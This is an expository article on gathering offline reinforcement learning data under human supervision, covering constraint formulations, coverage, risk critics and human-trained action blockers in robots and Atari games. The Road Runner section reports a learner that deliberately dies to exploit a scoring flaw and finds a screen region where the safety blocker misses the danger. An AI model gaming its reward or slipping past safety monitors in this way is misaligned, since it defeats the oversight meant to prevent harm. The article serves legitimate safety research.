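# Collecting Safe Offline Data for Reinforcement Learning Under Human Supervision: Cost and Limits

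## Learning a controller from recorded data, and where the danger goes

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a score for the result, and shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. A bad trial in a simulator wastes some computing time, but on a physical machine it can wreck the machine or injure someone nearby. In offline reinforcement learning, the controller instead learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, without acting in the environment during training.

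If a machine has to act in a dangerous place to produce the recorded data, the danger moves from training to data collection without being reduced, so people often supervise the collection. In this setting, a supervisor is a person who can stop the machine, correct it or take over its controls.

### A robot near a drop

A wheeled robot carries boxes across a loading dock with an open edge on one side. Its *state* is everything relevant about its current situation, including its position, heading and speed. Its *action* is a speed and steering command, issued several times a second. The *reward* is a number given at each step, such as ten points for delivering a box and a small deduction for each second spent. A *policy* is the rule the controller uses to choose an action in each state, and is now usually a neural network. A *trajectory* is the record of one run as a sequence of alternating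 states and actions, ending when the box arrives or the robot goes over the edge. Control engineers use different terms for some of these. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) call the action a control input and treat "feedback controller" and "policy" as synonyms.

The formal version is the Markov decision process, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out for this field. It adds the probabilities with which an action in one state leads to the next state, and a discount factor γ, a number no greater than 1 that shrinks later rewards. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

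J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where E is the average over the trajectories that π itself would produce. The probability of any one trajectory is a long product: the chance of the starting state, then for each step the chance that the policy picks that action, times the chance that the physics lead to the state that followed. The designer can change only the policy's share of that product. Changing it sends the robot to different parts of the dock, and most of the trouble with recorded data starts there.

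### Writing down the safety requirement

Nothing in J(π) forbids a fall. The designer could deduct points for one, but then enough deliveries would pay for it. The constrained Markov decision process keeps a separate account instead. It adds a cost c, here 1 for going over the edge and 0 otherwise, and a limit ξ:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ξ.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing the constraint. It counts the limit on expected discounted cost among the most popular, largely because cost then has the same mathematical form as reward. But when the discount factor γ is below 1, a fall late in the run counts for less than an early one. Another version limits the probability that the robot enters an unsafe state at any point in the run. This is closer to what most people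 mean by safety, but much harder to optimise directly. Some researchers therefore limit the expected number of unsafe steps, which is a cautious substitute because the probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violations.

All of these tolerate some falls. If ξ is 0.01 and we ignore discounting, a policy that drives off the dock once in every hundred runs is within the limit, which means about a hundred falls in ten thousand runs. That may be acceptable if a fall only scuffs a bumper, but not if a heavy robot lands on a person. In that case, the cost must stay at zero at every step with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues connect such step-by-step requirements with planetary exploration and medical treatment, where the constraint has to hold during learning as well as afterwards. They also point out that ordinary reinforcement learning theory assumes the controller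 can eventually get from any state to any other. That assumption fails here because a robot that has fallen off the dock can't get back onto it.

A *constraint violation* is any event that the safety requirement forbids. A *catastrophe* is a violation that the supervisor will not accept even once, including at the start of training. Much published work is unsuitable where a violation would be a catastrophe. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) note in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that some methods violate the constraints during training and produce a compliant policy at the end.

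Testing cannot establish that a policy never falls. A policy that falls in 1% of runs has about a one in twenty chance of completing 300 runs without a fall. Reinforcement learning that works without a model of the system's dynamics does not provide this assurance either. Schoellig and colleagues list its closed-loop guarantees as "none intrinsic" in their table of method families.

### Online, offline, and in rounds

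In online learning, the latest version of the policy collects the data it learns from. On the dock, an untrained network would steer the robot, occasionally try random commands in case one works better, and learn to avoid the edge by falling off it. In offline learning, a *behaviour policy* has already collected the data, and the learned policy doesn't control the robot until training is over. The behaviour policy can be software or a person, such as a dockworker with a joystick.

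Growing-batch learning falls between these. Engineers deploy a fixed policy, let it collect a batch of experience, add the batch to the old data, retrain offline, and deploy the result. In recommender systems, updating a policy live is typically not possible, and *MBCAL* (2019) describes the cycle there as two alternating stages, with the policy frozen during collection. According to Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, the first policy usually learns from the logs of whatever ran the system before, either human operators or an opaque controller. Engineers then use the data that policy collects to train the next one, and so on.

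This cycle seems to be the normal case in practice, although the evidence comes from people who build such systems, and nobody seems to have measured how common it is. Emedom-Nnamdi, Friesen and colleagues write in *Knowledge Transfer from Teachers to Learners in Growing-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that where continual interaction is impractical, engineers typically train either from old logs or in growing batches. Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna, at Siemens, write in *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search* (2024) that running a learned policy in a plant inevitably produces new data, so learning and deployment can alternate for as long as the plant lasts. The new data is also useful because offline training cannot explore. If nobody ever recorded the quick route behind the pillars, the algorithm may have no way to find it.

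Research comparisons often use a single fixed dataset so that every method learns from the same data. *OVOGO* (2026), a method for robot policies that take in images and instructions, does this for its main results. Its additional experiment alternates between collecting data and retraining, with 100 new episodes on each of ten tasks per round. In *π∗0.6* (2025), by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, robots that fold laundry and make espresso also go through repeated rounds of data collection and retraining.

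*Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit account of the human work in each round. An operator first records 100 demonstrations for each real-world task. Each later round has 50 episodes in which the policy runs without help, to measure its performance, and another 50 (100 for a cable-routing task) in which the operator sets out the objects, watches, and takes over when the policy fails. The policy stays frozen within a round, partly because stable behaviour is better for a physical robot and partly so that all the outcomes reflect the same policy.

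Learning in rounds has drawbacks. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues say that only a limited number of cycles is feasible and that the data are poorer and less varied than continual interaction would give. Amin and colleagues found that even one round often brought a large improvement, so some projects may need few. But each round puts a new policy in control of a machine it has never run before, and what the supervisor learned about how the previous policy behaved only partly applies to the new one.

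### What goes wrong with actions nobody recorded

Suppose all the recordings come from a careful driver who always turns back two metres from the edge. At that spot the data contain many examples of turning back and none of driving on.

Many methods learn a function Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Q-learning, the textbook algorithm, moves each estimate towards the target

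r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

The reward r and the next state s′ come from the recording, but the maximum is taken over every action available in s′, including those that nobody tried. If nobody tried "drive on" there, the network still outputs a value for it, extrapolated from parts of the dock where driving on worked well. Suppose that estimate is 8, turning back is worth 6, and the true value of driving on is −100. The target uses the 8, and the inflated value passes back to the state one step earlier, then to the one before that. Taking a maximum also adds a systematic upward bias, because among several poor estimates it favors those that are too high.

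An offline learner gets no new data during training, so it can't correct a mistaken estimate by driving on and falling, as an online learner would. The mistake appears when the new policy first drives the real robot.

This is a case of *distribution shift*, the difference between the situations in the training data and those that a new policy reaches. Levine and colleagues use a result from imitation learning to illustrate how fast it can grow. If a policy learns to copy an expert from perfectly labelled recordings, with an error rate of ε on the recorded states, the best available bound on its mistakes over a run of H steps grows with H²ε. One mistake can take the robot into an unfamiliar state, where it may keep making mistakes until the run ends. If the learned policy gathers new states and an expert labels the right action in each, the bound grows only with Hε. With 200 steps and an error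 rate of one in a thousand, the two terms are 40 and 0.2. These are worst cases, and Levine and colleagues note that the example concerns imitation, not offline reinforcement learning proper. It still points to a difficulty, because the improvement comes from letting an imperfect policy control the robot, which is what offline learning was supposed to avoid on the dock.

Penalising the new policy for departing from the behaviour policy limits the shift without requiring new driving. Amin and colleagues describe this as common practice when training takes many steps on the same data. The penalty also limits improvement, since a policy held close to the careful driver's cannot become much better than the careful driver.

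Recording more widely has limited benefit, because even an even spread of starting positions does not guarantee good *coverage*. Coverage is how well a dataset represents the situations and actions that the learned policy will meet. A policy that Ankile and colleagues trained on evenly spread starts succeeded 86% of the time, but 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions.

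### Where the recordings come from

Learning from existing logs exposes nobody to new risk, because any danger involved in a hospital's past treatments or a dockworker's old shifts is over. But these logs also contain less information about danger than any other source. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues expect safety violations to be very rare in them, and add that the system's owners often take the constraints for granted and never state them. For example, if no dockworker drove off the edge of the dock, the learner has no example of that mistake, and quite possibly no written rule against it.

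Collecting demonstrations creates new risk because a physical machine moves. A person usually gives them by *teleoperation*, steering the robot remotely, so the remaining risks are human error and broken hardware. Human error is common enough that *Learning Where it Matters* (2026), a study of robot arms doing contact tasks, counts failed teleoperated episodes separately and excludes them from training. Recorded demonstrations are logs, and reusing them adds no further risk.

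The risk of scripted or random behaviour is harder to judge because it depends on what the machine can reach. In the same study, the arm collected data on its own, taking a random action with probability 0.8, and each episode was cut off after ten seconds. That setup may be sensible for short movements around a contact point, but it would be absurd on the loading dock.

Rollouts, the runs of a learned policy, create new exposure to danger. Their behaviour is also the least familiar, because distribution shift makes the policy hard to predict where its behaviour differs from the data. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) notes that each physical trial takes robot time, resets and oversight, and causes wear, and that rolling back the software does not repair a damaged object. Practical datasets tend to mix sources. Amin and colleagues combine demonstrations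 with rollouts, some fully autonomous and some monitored by an expert who can step in.

### The supervisor's four jobs

"Human supervision" covers at least four kinds of work. Because one person often does all of them, it is easy to think a system provides one kind when it only provides another.

Preventing harm is the supervisor's one time-critical job, because they must block a command or take over the controls before the harm occurs. Some systems have an automatic fallback controller for this, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues argue that the learned policy should not explicitly rely on it.

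A correction shows the machine what it should have done. An emergency stop prevents the fall but doesn't show a better way to deliver the box. Even a full takeover teaches less than it seems to. Amin and colleagues found takeovers useful against large mistakes, but they describe intervening as disruptive and say that even experts cannot keep the quality of their interventions consistent or use them to improve subtler things such as speed. Ankile and colleagues noticed that because a correction starts after the error, it teaches the robot how to recover but not how to avoid the error. When a robot drops an object, the operator in their system first completes the correction, then resets the scene and demonstrates the whole task without the drop.

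Outcomes can be labelled after the run is over. A real robot receives no reward automatically, so a person, a hand-written check or a learned detector has to judge each attempt, as Luo and colleagues explain. Amin and colleagues build their entire reward from one label per episode: each step subtracts one point, a successful ending adds no penalty, and a failed ending adds a large one. Such a label takes little effort to collect, but it doesn't record near misses. A run that delivers the box after passing within a hand's width of the edge counts as a success.

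Someone must approve a new policy before it collects any data. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues report that system owners usually demand a minimum level of performance before they grant access. The approver can try to estimate performance from old recordings. The basic method weights each recorded run by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it than the old one, multiplying the probability ratios from each step. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 recorded actions, that single run receives a weight of about a million and dominates the estimate. The estimate is therefore least reliable for the policies that differ most from the old one, where approval matters most. The alternative is to watch the policy run without help, as Ankile and colleagues do for 50 episodes a round. Their robots work with small objects, and a failure may mean a dropped part.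 Next to an open edge, the same test would require letting the policy drive unaided before the approver knows whether it can do so safely.

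## Why a person is needed while the data are gathered

The usual way to let an untested policy drive near the edge of the dock is to have someone stand by with a stop button. The case for doing so rests on four premises:

1. To learn safe control, an algorithm needs examples of success and also examples near or beyond the boundary where violations begin.
2. Collecting those dangerous examples means acting near danger.
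3. An algorithm without prior knowledge cannot recognise a danger that is missing from its data.
4. Written rules and simulators do not cover every danger.

Therefore, the argument goes, a person must watch. Every one of these premises has exceptions, and some of the exceptions are common.

### How much danger a dataset has to contain

Theorists measure coverage with a ratio. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, define it for a policy π as

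C_π = max over all (s, a) of d_π(s, a) / d_D(s, a).

Here d_π(s, a) is the share of time π would spend taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted, and d_D(s, a) is that pair's share of the dataset. If the policy would spend 2% of its time in the lane behind the pillars, and only 0.02% of the recordings come from there, C_π is at least 100. If nobody recorded the lane, C_π is infinite. Under certain assumptions about the functions the algorithm can represent, the error in the policy's estimated reward grows with √(C_π/n), where n is the number of recorded steps. A ratio of 100 therefore requires a hundred times as much data as a ratio of 1 to reach the same accuracy.

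That is a lot, but far less than weighting whole runs would take. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state and two actions, where the behaviour policy picks at random and the new policy always picks the same action. The weight of a run that matches the new policy doubles with every step, while C_π stays at 2.

Older theory required a small ratio for every policy the algorithm might consider. On the dock, some of those policies drive off the edge, so the data would have to include falls. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this requirement as often too restrictive in practice. A weaker requirement is that the data cover one good policy, regardless of what else they contain. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) calls this arguably the weakest assumption that still allows accurate learning of the best achievable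 value.

Algorithms manage with so little by being *pessimistic*. The fewer recordings there are of an action, the more they subtract from its estimated value, so an unrecorded "drive on" gets a low value instead of an inflated one. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, present a method that can compete with any policy the data cover, provided that the true dynamics are among the models it can represent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021) with proving that if the ratio for the best policy is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the behaviour policy. This must be a worst-case result, since the data might still cover another policy that is better than the behaviour policy.

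A learner therefore doesn't always need examples from beyond the boundary. If the careful driver's recordings contain a good delivery route, a pessimistic algorithm can learn it without a single fall. It needs examples near the edge only if the good route goes there. The difficulty is getting such recordings. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a dataset with perfect coverage exists for every problem, because the best policy's own runs provide one, but that this doesn't help a learner that still has to find that policy.

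Adding a safety limit can bring back the stronger coverage requirement. A common way to enforce a limit is to penalise violations and adjust the penalty during training according to how far the current policy is from the limit. The algorithm then has to estimate the violations of every policy it tries during training, including bad ones that the data do not cover. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) avoids these estimates by optimising the share of time spent on each state and action. Its algorithm needs the data to cover only one optimal policy, but it guarantees only a "near-feasible" policy, which may miss the limit by a small margin. Even a small margin is too much where a violation would be catastrophic, and making it ten times smaller takes roughly a hundred times as much data.

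Experimental evidence also suggests that training only on safe data can leave unsafe actions probable. *SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) examined methods that learn reusable skills from recordings and combine them into new behaviour. Training on safe examples raises the probability of the recorded actions but does nothing to lower the probability of unsafe ones, and generative networks sometimes give high probability to inputs unlike their training data. On held-out data from a simulated grasping task, an existing method called PARROT gave high probability to unsafe actions.

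SAFER adds a term that lowers the probability of recorded unsafe actions, so it needs recordings of them. Slack and colleagues used a scripted policy with random noise to collect a million simulated steps, and labelled each one as safe or unsafe. A violation meant touching the container that held the object. On six test tasks, SAFER had the highest success rate of five methods and the fewest violations, between 7 and 1,707 in 50,000 steps. On two of the tasks, the difference in violations between SAFER and PARROT was well within the variation between runs. The unsafe examples probably helped, but not equally on every task, and they did not prevent all violations.

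### A risk critic trained on recorded violations

Following one well-covered route does not require knowing where danger begins. A learner that keeps trying new actions does need to know, and Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, taught it from recorded violations. Their method has a task policy, which pursues the reward, and a recovery policy, which steers back to safety. The switch between them is a *risk critic*, a learned estimate of the probability that an action leads to a later violation:

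Q_risk(sₜ, aₜ) = cₜ + (1 − cₜ) γ_risk E[Q_risk(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)].

The term cₜ is 1 if the state sₜ is a violation and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the possible next states and the actions the current policy would choose there. This is a Bellman equation, the recursive form that underlies Q-learning, with violations in place of rewards. The factor (1 − cₜ) stops the recursion at a violation, because the run ends there.

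With γ_risk equal to 1, the result is the probability of a future violation. A smaller value makes distant violations count for less. In one simulated navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues set γ_risk to 0.8 and let the recovery policy take over whenever the estimate exceeded 0.3. If the critic is perfectly accurate, a collision that is certain to happen in five steps gets an estimate of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, which triggers the recovery policy. At six steps the estimate is about 0.26, so the task policy stays in control.

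All of these numbers depend on recorded violations. If cₜ is 0 throughout the dataset, a critic that outputs 0 for every action fits the equation perfectly. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore pretrain the critic and the recovery policy on data with violations before the task policy acts. They acknowledge that producing such data requires violating the constraints, and suggest collecting it with human-defined policies or under human supervision so that the robot has fewer uncontrolled violations later.

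The researchers' own experiments used only the human-defined policies. In the navigation tasks, a script placed the simulated robot and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In the tasks that required lifting one block out of a group, a script guided the gripper to the block and added noise close to it, so that blocks were likely to topple. Each simulated dataset had 8,000 to 20,000 steps, of which 363 to 3,466 contained a violation. The researchers did the same on a physical surgical robot, steering its arm into 3D-printed obstacles, and 649 of the 6,000 recorded steps contained a violation.

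Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's in simulation and 3 times better on the physical robot, where each method had three runs. Leaving out the pretraining hurt performance much more than freezing the critic and recovery policy afterwards. For one of the block tasks, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance. At the full dataset's violation rate, about 18 of those steps would include a violation. A few deliberate violations may therefore be enough for a simple task, if they do little damage.

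On the physical robot, every violation happened while the recovery policy was inactive, so the critic had not detected the danger in time. In most of the simulated tasks, the recovery policy was usually already in control when a violation happened but failed to prevent it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) keeps this framework but changes what the critic estimates. According to the paper, Recovery RL's critic estimates the risk under a task policy that is still learning, so it flags many states from which a better policy could recover. The new critic estimates the risk under the recovery policy instead. Ideally, it flags only *dead ends*, states from which no policy can avoid a violation, such as a car being too close to an obstacle to brake in time. The change reduced violations during training in four of five simulated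 navigation tasks, and in one of those four it also raised the average reward from 1.2 to 14.1.

Zhang and colleagues say the framework needs wide coverage of unsafe trajectories. They used two million steps, half from training an unconstrained learner and half from random actions, which they added because the learner's own failures were too alike. Their violation counts begin after pretraining, so they exclude any violations during data collection. An unconstrained learner of the same type had between 1,642 and 31,450 violations in the five tasks. Violations during collection hardly matter in a simulator, but they would account for most of the cost on a real dock.

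One comparison by Zhang and colleagues is good evidence that recorded violations are useful. Implicit Q-Learning, an offline method that does not account for safety separately, had violation rates between 9.5% and 94% in testing. When they added their pretrained critic and recovery policy to it, the rates fell to between 0% and 11.6%.

### Whether anyone has to go near the edge

Records of past accidents can provide examples of danger without putting anyone at new risk. Thananjeyan and colleagues mention a robot's earlier failures on other tasks as a possible source. But the logs of a working system tend to contain very few violations, and data from a collision between forklifts may be of little use for a small delivery robot.

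Another way is to move the boundary. An engineer could paint a line two metres inside the edge of the dock and count crossing it as the violation, so the recordings contain violations but no falls. Thananjeyan and colleagues did something like this in a second experiment on the surgical robot, where the forbidden region was an invisible zone in the middle of the workspace. The method depends on someone knowing where to draw the line, and it gives no data on what happens beyond the line, such as how the wheels behave on the worn metal lip at the edge.

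Slack and colleagues write that SAFER may have difficulty learning safety constraints that generalise where there are no earlier failures and no way to simulate them. Someone can then arrange a controlled violation, as the scripts did with the surgical robot, unless the violation would be catastrophic. In that case, the remaining source of safety labels is human judgement. A supervisor who stops a robot a metre from an edge labels its action as dangerous before it falls. Probably the best reason to have a person there is that, besides preventing accidents, they can provide labels that would otherwise require an accident.

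### Dangers missing from the data

Two docks could have identical recordings that all stop at the same point, even though the floor continues beyond that point on one dock and drops away on the other. An algorithm that has only the recordings must produce the same policy for both, however long it trains.

This reasoning seems sound, but it applies only to an algorithm without prior knowledge, and engineers usually have some. A robot moving at speed v with braking deceleration b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 2 metres per second, braking at 1 metre per second squared, that is 2 metres. A controller with a map of the dock can therefore reject a full-speed approach to the edge from 1.5 metres away, even if no robot has ever fallen. Thananjeyan and colleagues describe methods that use approximately known dynamics to keep a robot within a set of safe states, and another that switches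 to a hand-designed safety controller when the predicted risk is high. Zhang and colleagues mention methods that use a model to look ahead for unrecoverable states, but add that a model of the dynamics is hard to obtain in real problems. If the model is learned, its predictions beyond the last recorded point are extrapolations too.

A pessimistic algorithm that rejects everything unfamiliar doesn't have to recognise a danger, but it can leave a robot nearly useless. When Zhang and colleagues attached Recovery RL's critic and recovery policy to task policies that they had trained separately, without safety constraints, the recovery policy took between 42% and 99% of the steps. On one task the average reward dropped from 16.7 to 0.1. A robot that stays in familiar situations also collects little of the new data it was sent out to gather.

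Keeping to recorded actions can be the wrong choice near danger, because in some states every recorded action may have ended in a violation. Zhang and colleagues argue that an unrecorded action is then better, and a version of their method limited to recorded actions was unsafe.

### What rules and simulators leave out

In a household example from Slack and colleagues, a robot can safely drop a sponge but not a hot cast-iron pot. There are so many ways to be unsafe with a pot or a knife that it is difficult to write a violation test for every task. Checking whether the robot has cut an apple in half is easy by comparison. Even a good rule depends on its assumptions. If oil on the dock halves the braking force, the stopping distance doubles from 2 metres to 4, and a rule written for a dry floor will still allow a full-speed approach from 3 metres away.

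Simulators have the same weakness, because a simulator includes the oil only if its designers thought of it. They are weakest where people are part of the environment, as in Jiang and Xie's examples of clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education, where an accurate simulator would have to reproduce human psychology or biology. Robots and cars are easier to simulate. Levine and colleagues call training in simulation and then transferring to the real world pragmatic and often effective, although they also see its popularity as a sign of how limited offline methods were in 2020.

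Rules and simulators do not cover every danger, but many projects don't need them to. For a slow arm with a force limit, working in a locked cage, the uncovered dangers may amount to a broken gripper. A company with a trusted controller may not need them to either. It can log normal operation without changing any decision, as Jiang and Xie point out, and learn from the logs, though these mostly cover what the controller already does. In one-step problems such as choosing a news article to show, engineers often add a small amount of random choice to widen the coverage. This is harmless there, but random steering commands near the edge could cause harm.

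### When the conclusion follows

The four premises do not strictly imply that a person must watch, because the argument also assumes that the person would see the danger in time and could act on it. A robot moving at 2 metres per second covers the last 2 metres of the dock in one second. If it needs all of that distance to brake, a supervisor who presses the button at the 2-metre mark is already too late. In that case, a physical barrier would be better than an attentive person.

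The argument for a supervisor is strong for a new robot on an unfamiliar dock. The robot has to act there to produce the data, the existing logs do not cover a good policy, and a fall would do serious harm. Nobody has a model that predicts falls well enough, and the robot moves slowly enough for someone to stop it. The argument is weaker if any of these conditions is missing. The surgical robot that hit printed obstacles needed a script but no supervisor watching for each collision, because its designers could tolerate the collisions. A hospital that trains a policy on past treatment records needs a supervisor only once the learned policy starts choosing treatments and those choices become the next batch of data.

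## How a supervisor blocks dangerous actions

The most direct way for a supervisor at the loading dock to block a dangerous action is to check each of the robot's commands before it reaches the motors. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) turned this into a procedure called Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL) and tested it on three video games. Their learner improved online while a person watched, but the procedure doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, so a supervisor could also use it to oversee a frozen policy that collects a batch for offline training.

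### Checking one action at a time

At each time step, the policy proposes an action a in the current state s, and the person sees both before the action takes effect. The person allows any action that isn't catastrophic, even a bad one such as driving too slowly, because the learner has to be free to make ordinary mistakes. If the action is catastrophic, the person sends a safe action a* to the environment instead, and the learner receives a penalty r* in place of the reward for a*.

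On the dock, the learner might select "drive forward" when the robot is half a metre from the edge. The supervisor sends "stop", so the robot stays where it is, and the learner gets a penalty of, say, −50 for selecting that action.

Each decision also produces a label at no extra effort, because the system stores the pair (s, a) and whether the supervisor blocked it. When an action is blocked, the label records only the supervisor's prediction that it would end badly, which is never tested. A nervous supervisor will therefore label some safe actions as dangerous.

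### Handing over to a blocker

A learner may need 100 million time steps, more than anyone can watch. The person's hours grow with the number of observations they must judge before seeing enough dangers, so HIRL uses their decisions to train a replacement. This *blocker* is a classifier that takes the state and the proposed action and outputs a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for actions the person would probably have blocked. The person keeps watching until the blocker does well on labelled examples held out from its training.

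The designer must then choose a threshold, the score above which the blocker stops an action. Suppose a dangerous command scores 0.08. A threshold of 0.5 lets it through, while a threshold of 0.05 stops it along with many harmless commands. Missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm, so Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a very low threshold and raising it only until the learner can learn the task. On the dock, too low a threshold might stop the robot from ever approaching a truck. The threshold also depends on the dangers the person labeled, so it isn't guaranteed to stop a danger that looks different.

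A blocker also needs a way to replace the action it blocks. It could learn to imitate the person's substitutes, but Saunders and colleagues avoided this harder problem by writing a rule for each game. In Pong, where the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, the substitute was always "up". In Space Invaders, where the player moves sideways and shoots at descending aliens, it was the learner's own action without the shot. In Road Runner, a cartoon chase, the blocker refused the action and the learner had to choose again. It never refused the action it scored as least dangerous, so the learner could always take at least one action, even if every available action was deadly.

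Once the blocker takes over, the person leaves and the blocker stays for the rest of training.

### Results in three games

No researcher minds if a game character dies, so Saunders and colleagues picked an outcome in each game and declared it a catastrophe:

- Pong: the paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen.
- Space Invaders: the player shoots its own defensive barriers.
- Road Runner: the character dies on the first level, usually by touching the pursuing Coyote.

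Two authors oversaw an untrained learner for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. They then paused the game to train the blocker. When play resumed, the learner played at normal speed for 12 to 24 hours with the blocker as the only safeguard.

Blocking can slow its own data collection, as it did in Space Invaders. The learner started on the left of the screen. After a few penalties for shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and for many episodes never went under the other two. The supervisors would have needed an estimated 70 hours to collect examples of it shooting all three. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the center or on the right. This is easy in a game, but doing the same with a physical robot would mean deliberately placing it at each dangerous spot on the dock.

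Without oversight, the learner caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, deaths fell fifty-fold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but that is still about 100 deaths per million frames. HIRL therefore failed in Road Runner by the researchers' own definition, under which a single catastrophe is unacceptable.

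The Pong blocker also worked for learners it had not been trained on. Its training examples all came from one learner using the A3C algorithm. Saunders and colleagues then tested it on A3C learners with other network designs and settings, on a learner using a different algorithm (Double DQN), and on one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all of these learners still mastered the game. A blocker that transfers like this would greatly reduce human labour, since supervision collected for one policy could be reused for each new one. But the danger in Pong is especially easy to detect, because it can be recognised from the position of one paddle.

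### How Road Runner got past the blocker

In the game Road Runner, a character that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. Learners often discover this scoring flaw and die on purpose. A good blocker should make this impossible.

An early version of the blocker seemed to work, with few deaths for most of training apart from brief spikes. After 16 million frames, the death rate climbed almost to the level seen without oversight. Videos showed the character running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. The blocker stopped the usual version of this trick but not this one, presumably because the top of the screen looks unlike the rest of the game.

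The learner could find the gap without any information about the blocker. The blocker both replaces the dangerous action and applies the penalty, so when it misses a danger, neither happens. Dying in the corner then brings more points, and ordinary reward learning makes the learner go there more often. A frozen policy can't learn this behavior while it collects a batch, but the next policy might if it trains on a batch in which a missed danger earned a high reward.

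The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker, then trained it again. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Watching had taken 4.5 hours, so checking the labels was probably the best use of time in the experiment. For Road Runner and Space Invaders, they cleaned the labels partly by reviewing episodes and partly by looking at frames where the blocker disagreed with the recorded decision. The second check can find mistakes the person made through a moment of inattention, but not dangers they consistently failed to recognise.

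A later experiment gives another reason to distrust a blocker's test results. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) trained blockers on a small grid world where the learner has to reach a goal without stepping into water. They compared training examples from an ordinary learner, as in HIRL, with examples from a controller that used a learned model of the grid to plan ahead. According to the paper, the controller gave the blocker a better spread of situations.

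The blocker trained on 1,000 labelled steps from the planning controller caught 100% of the dangerous actions in a held-out test. The learner that used this blocker still entered the water 22 times during training, compared with 100 times without a blocker. The ordinary learner's blocker caught 96% in the test but only reduced the count from 188 to 157. Prakash and colleagues chose blockers that were not fully accurate so that differences between the methods would show. Distribution shift probably explains why the perfect test score did not carry over to training, since a learner under a blocker keeps changing and reaches situations that the test did not contain.

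### Penalties without blocking

Blocking and penalising are separate parts of HIRL, and keeping only the penalty would be simpler. The learner should then stop causing catastrophes after a few large penalties. Saunders and colleagues tested this with a learner that received penalties but was not blocked after the initial oversight. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than the total reward available in an episode, so that no reward gained through a catastrophe could outweigh it.

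The penalties greatly reduced the number of catastrophes, but the rate did not appear to be approaching zero in any of the games. The Space Invaders result is weaker evidence because the algorithm there clipped every reward to +1 or −1, which ruled out large penalties. Learners whose dangerous actions were blocked appeared to improve faster than those with penalties alone, and they reached much higher rewards.

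A learner may return to an action that has lost it a lot of reward for either of two reasons. One is chance, because A3C chooses actions at random according to probabilities, so even a very improbable action eventually comes up. The other is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses something it has learned as it trains on newer data. To separate the two, Saunders and colleagues switched off the random choice, the learning, or both, and counted how often the Pong learner *attempted* a catastrophe while the blocker prevented it from succeeding.

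| How the learner chose actions | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by probability | On | 0.012 |
| Always the most probable action | On | 0.079 |
| At random, by probability | Off | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | Off | 0 |

Removing the randomness while learning continued raised the rate, but stopping the learning cut it to a quarter. This is good evidence for forgetting, at least in this learner. The researchers also tracked the probability that the policy gave to a catastrophic action after it had mastered the game. This probability fluctuated between one in a billion and 0.3, so at times the policy treated the action almost like a normal choice.

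*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2018), a shorter version of the work, explains how the learner's success causes this. Once the learner avoids the danger, its new experience contains no examples of it. With further training, the learner gradually forgets to avoid the action, tries it again, and relearns from the penalty. The blocker avoids this cycle because it does not keep training.

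The finding applies less directly to offline learning. A3C learns from its latest experience and then discards it, while an offline learner can reuse the recorded penalties as long as they stay in the dataset. The problem could return if an engineer drops old batches to save space or trains mostly on recent ones.

### What has to be true for blocking to work

Saunders and colleagues restricted their experiments to *locally avoidable* catastrophes, which can be prevented by changing course just before they happen. In Pong, a paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can still move up. Losing a point often can't be prevented at the last moment, because the decisive mistake happened hundreds of frames earlier. A supervisor can block a locally avoidable catastrophe just by recognising that it is about to happen, but blocking other kinds requires understanding the task well enough to see which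 early action would make them inevitable.

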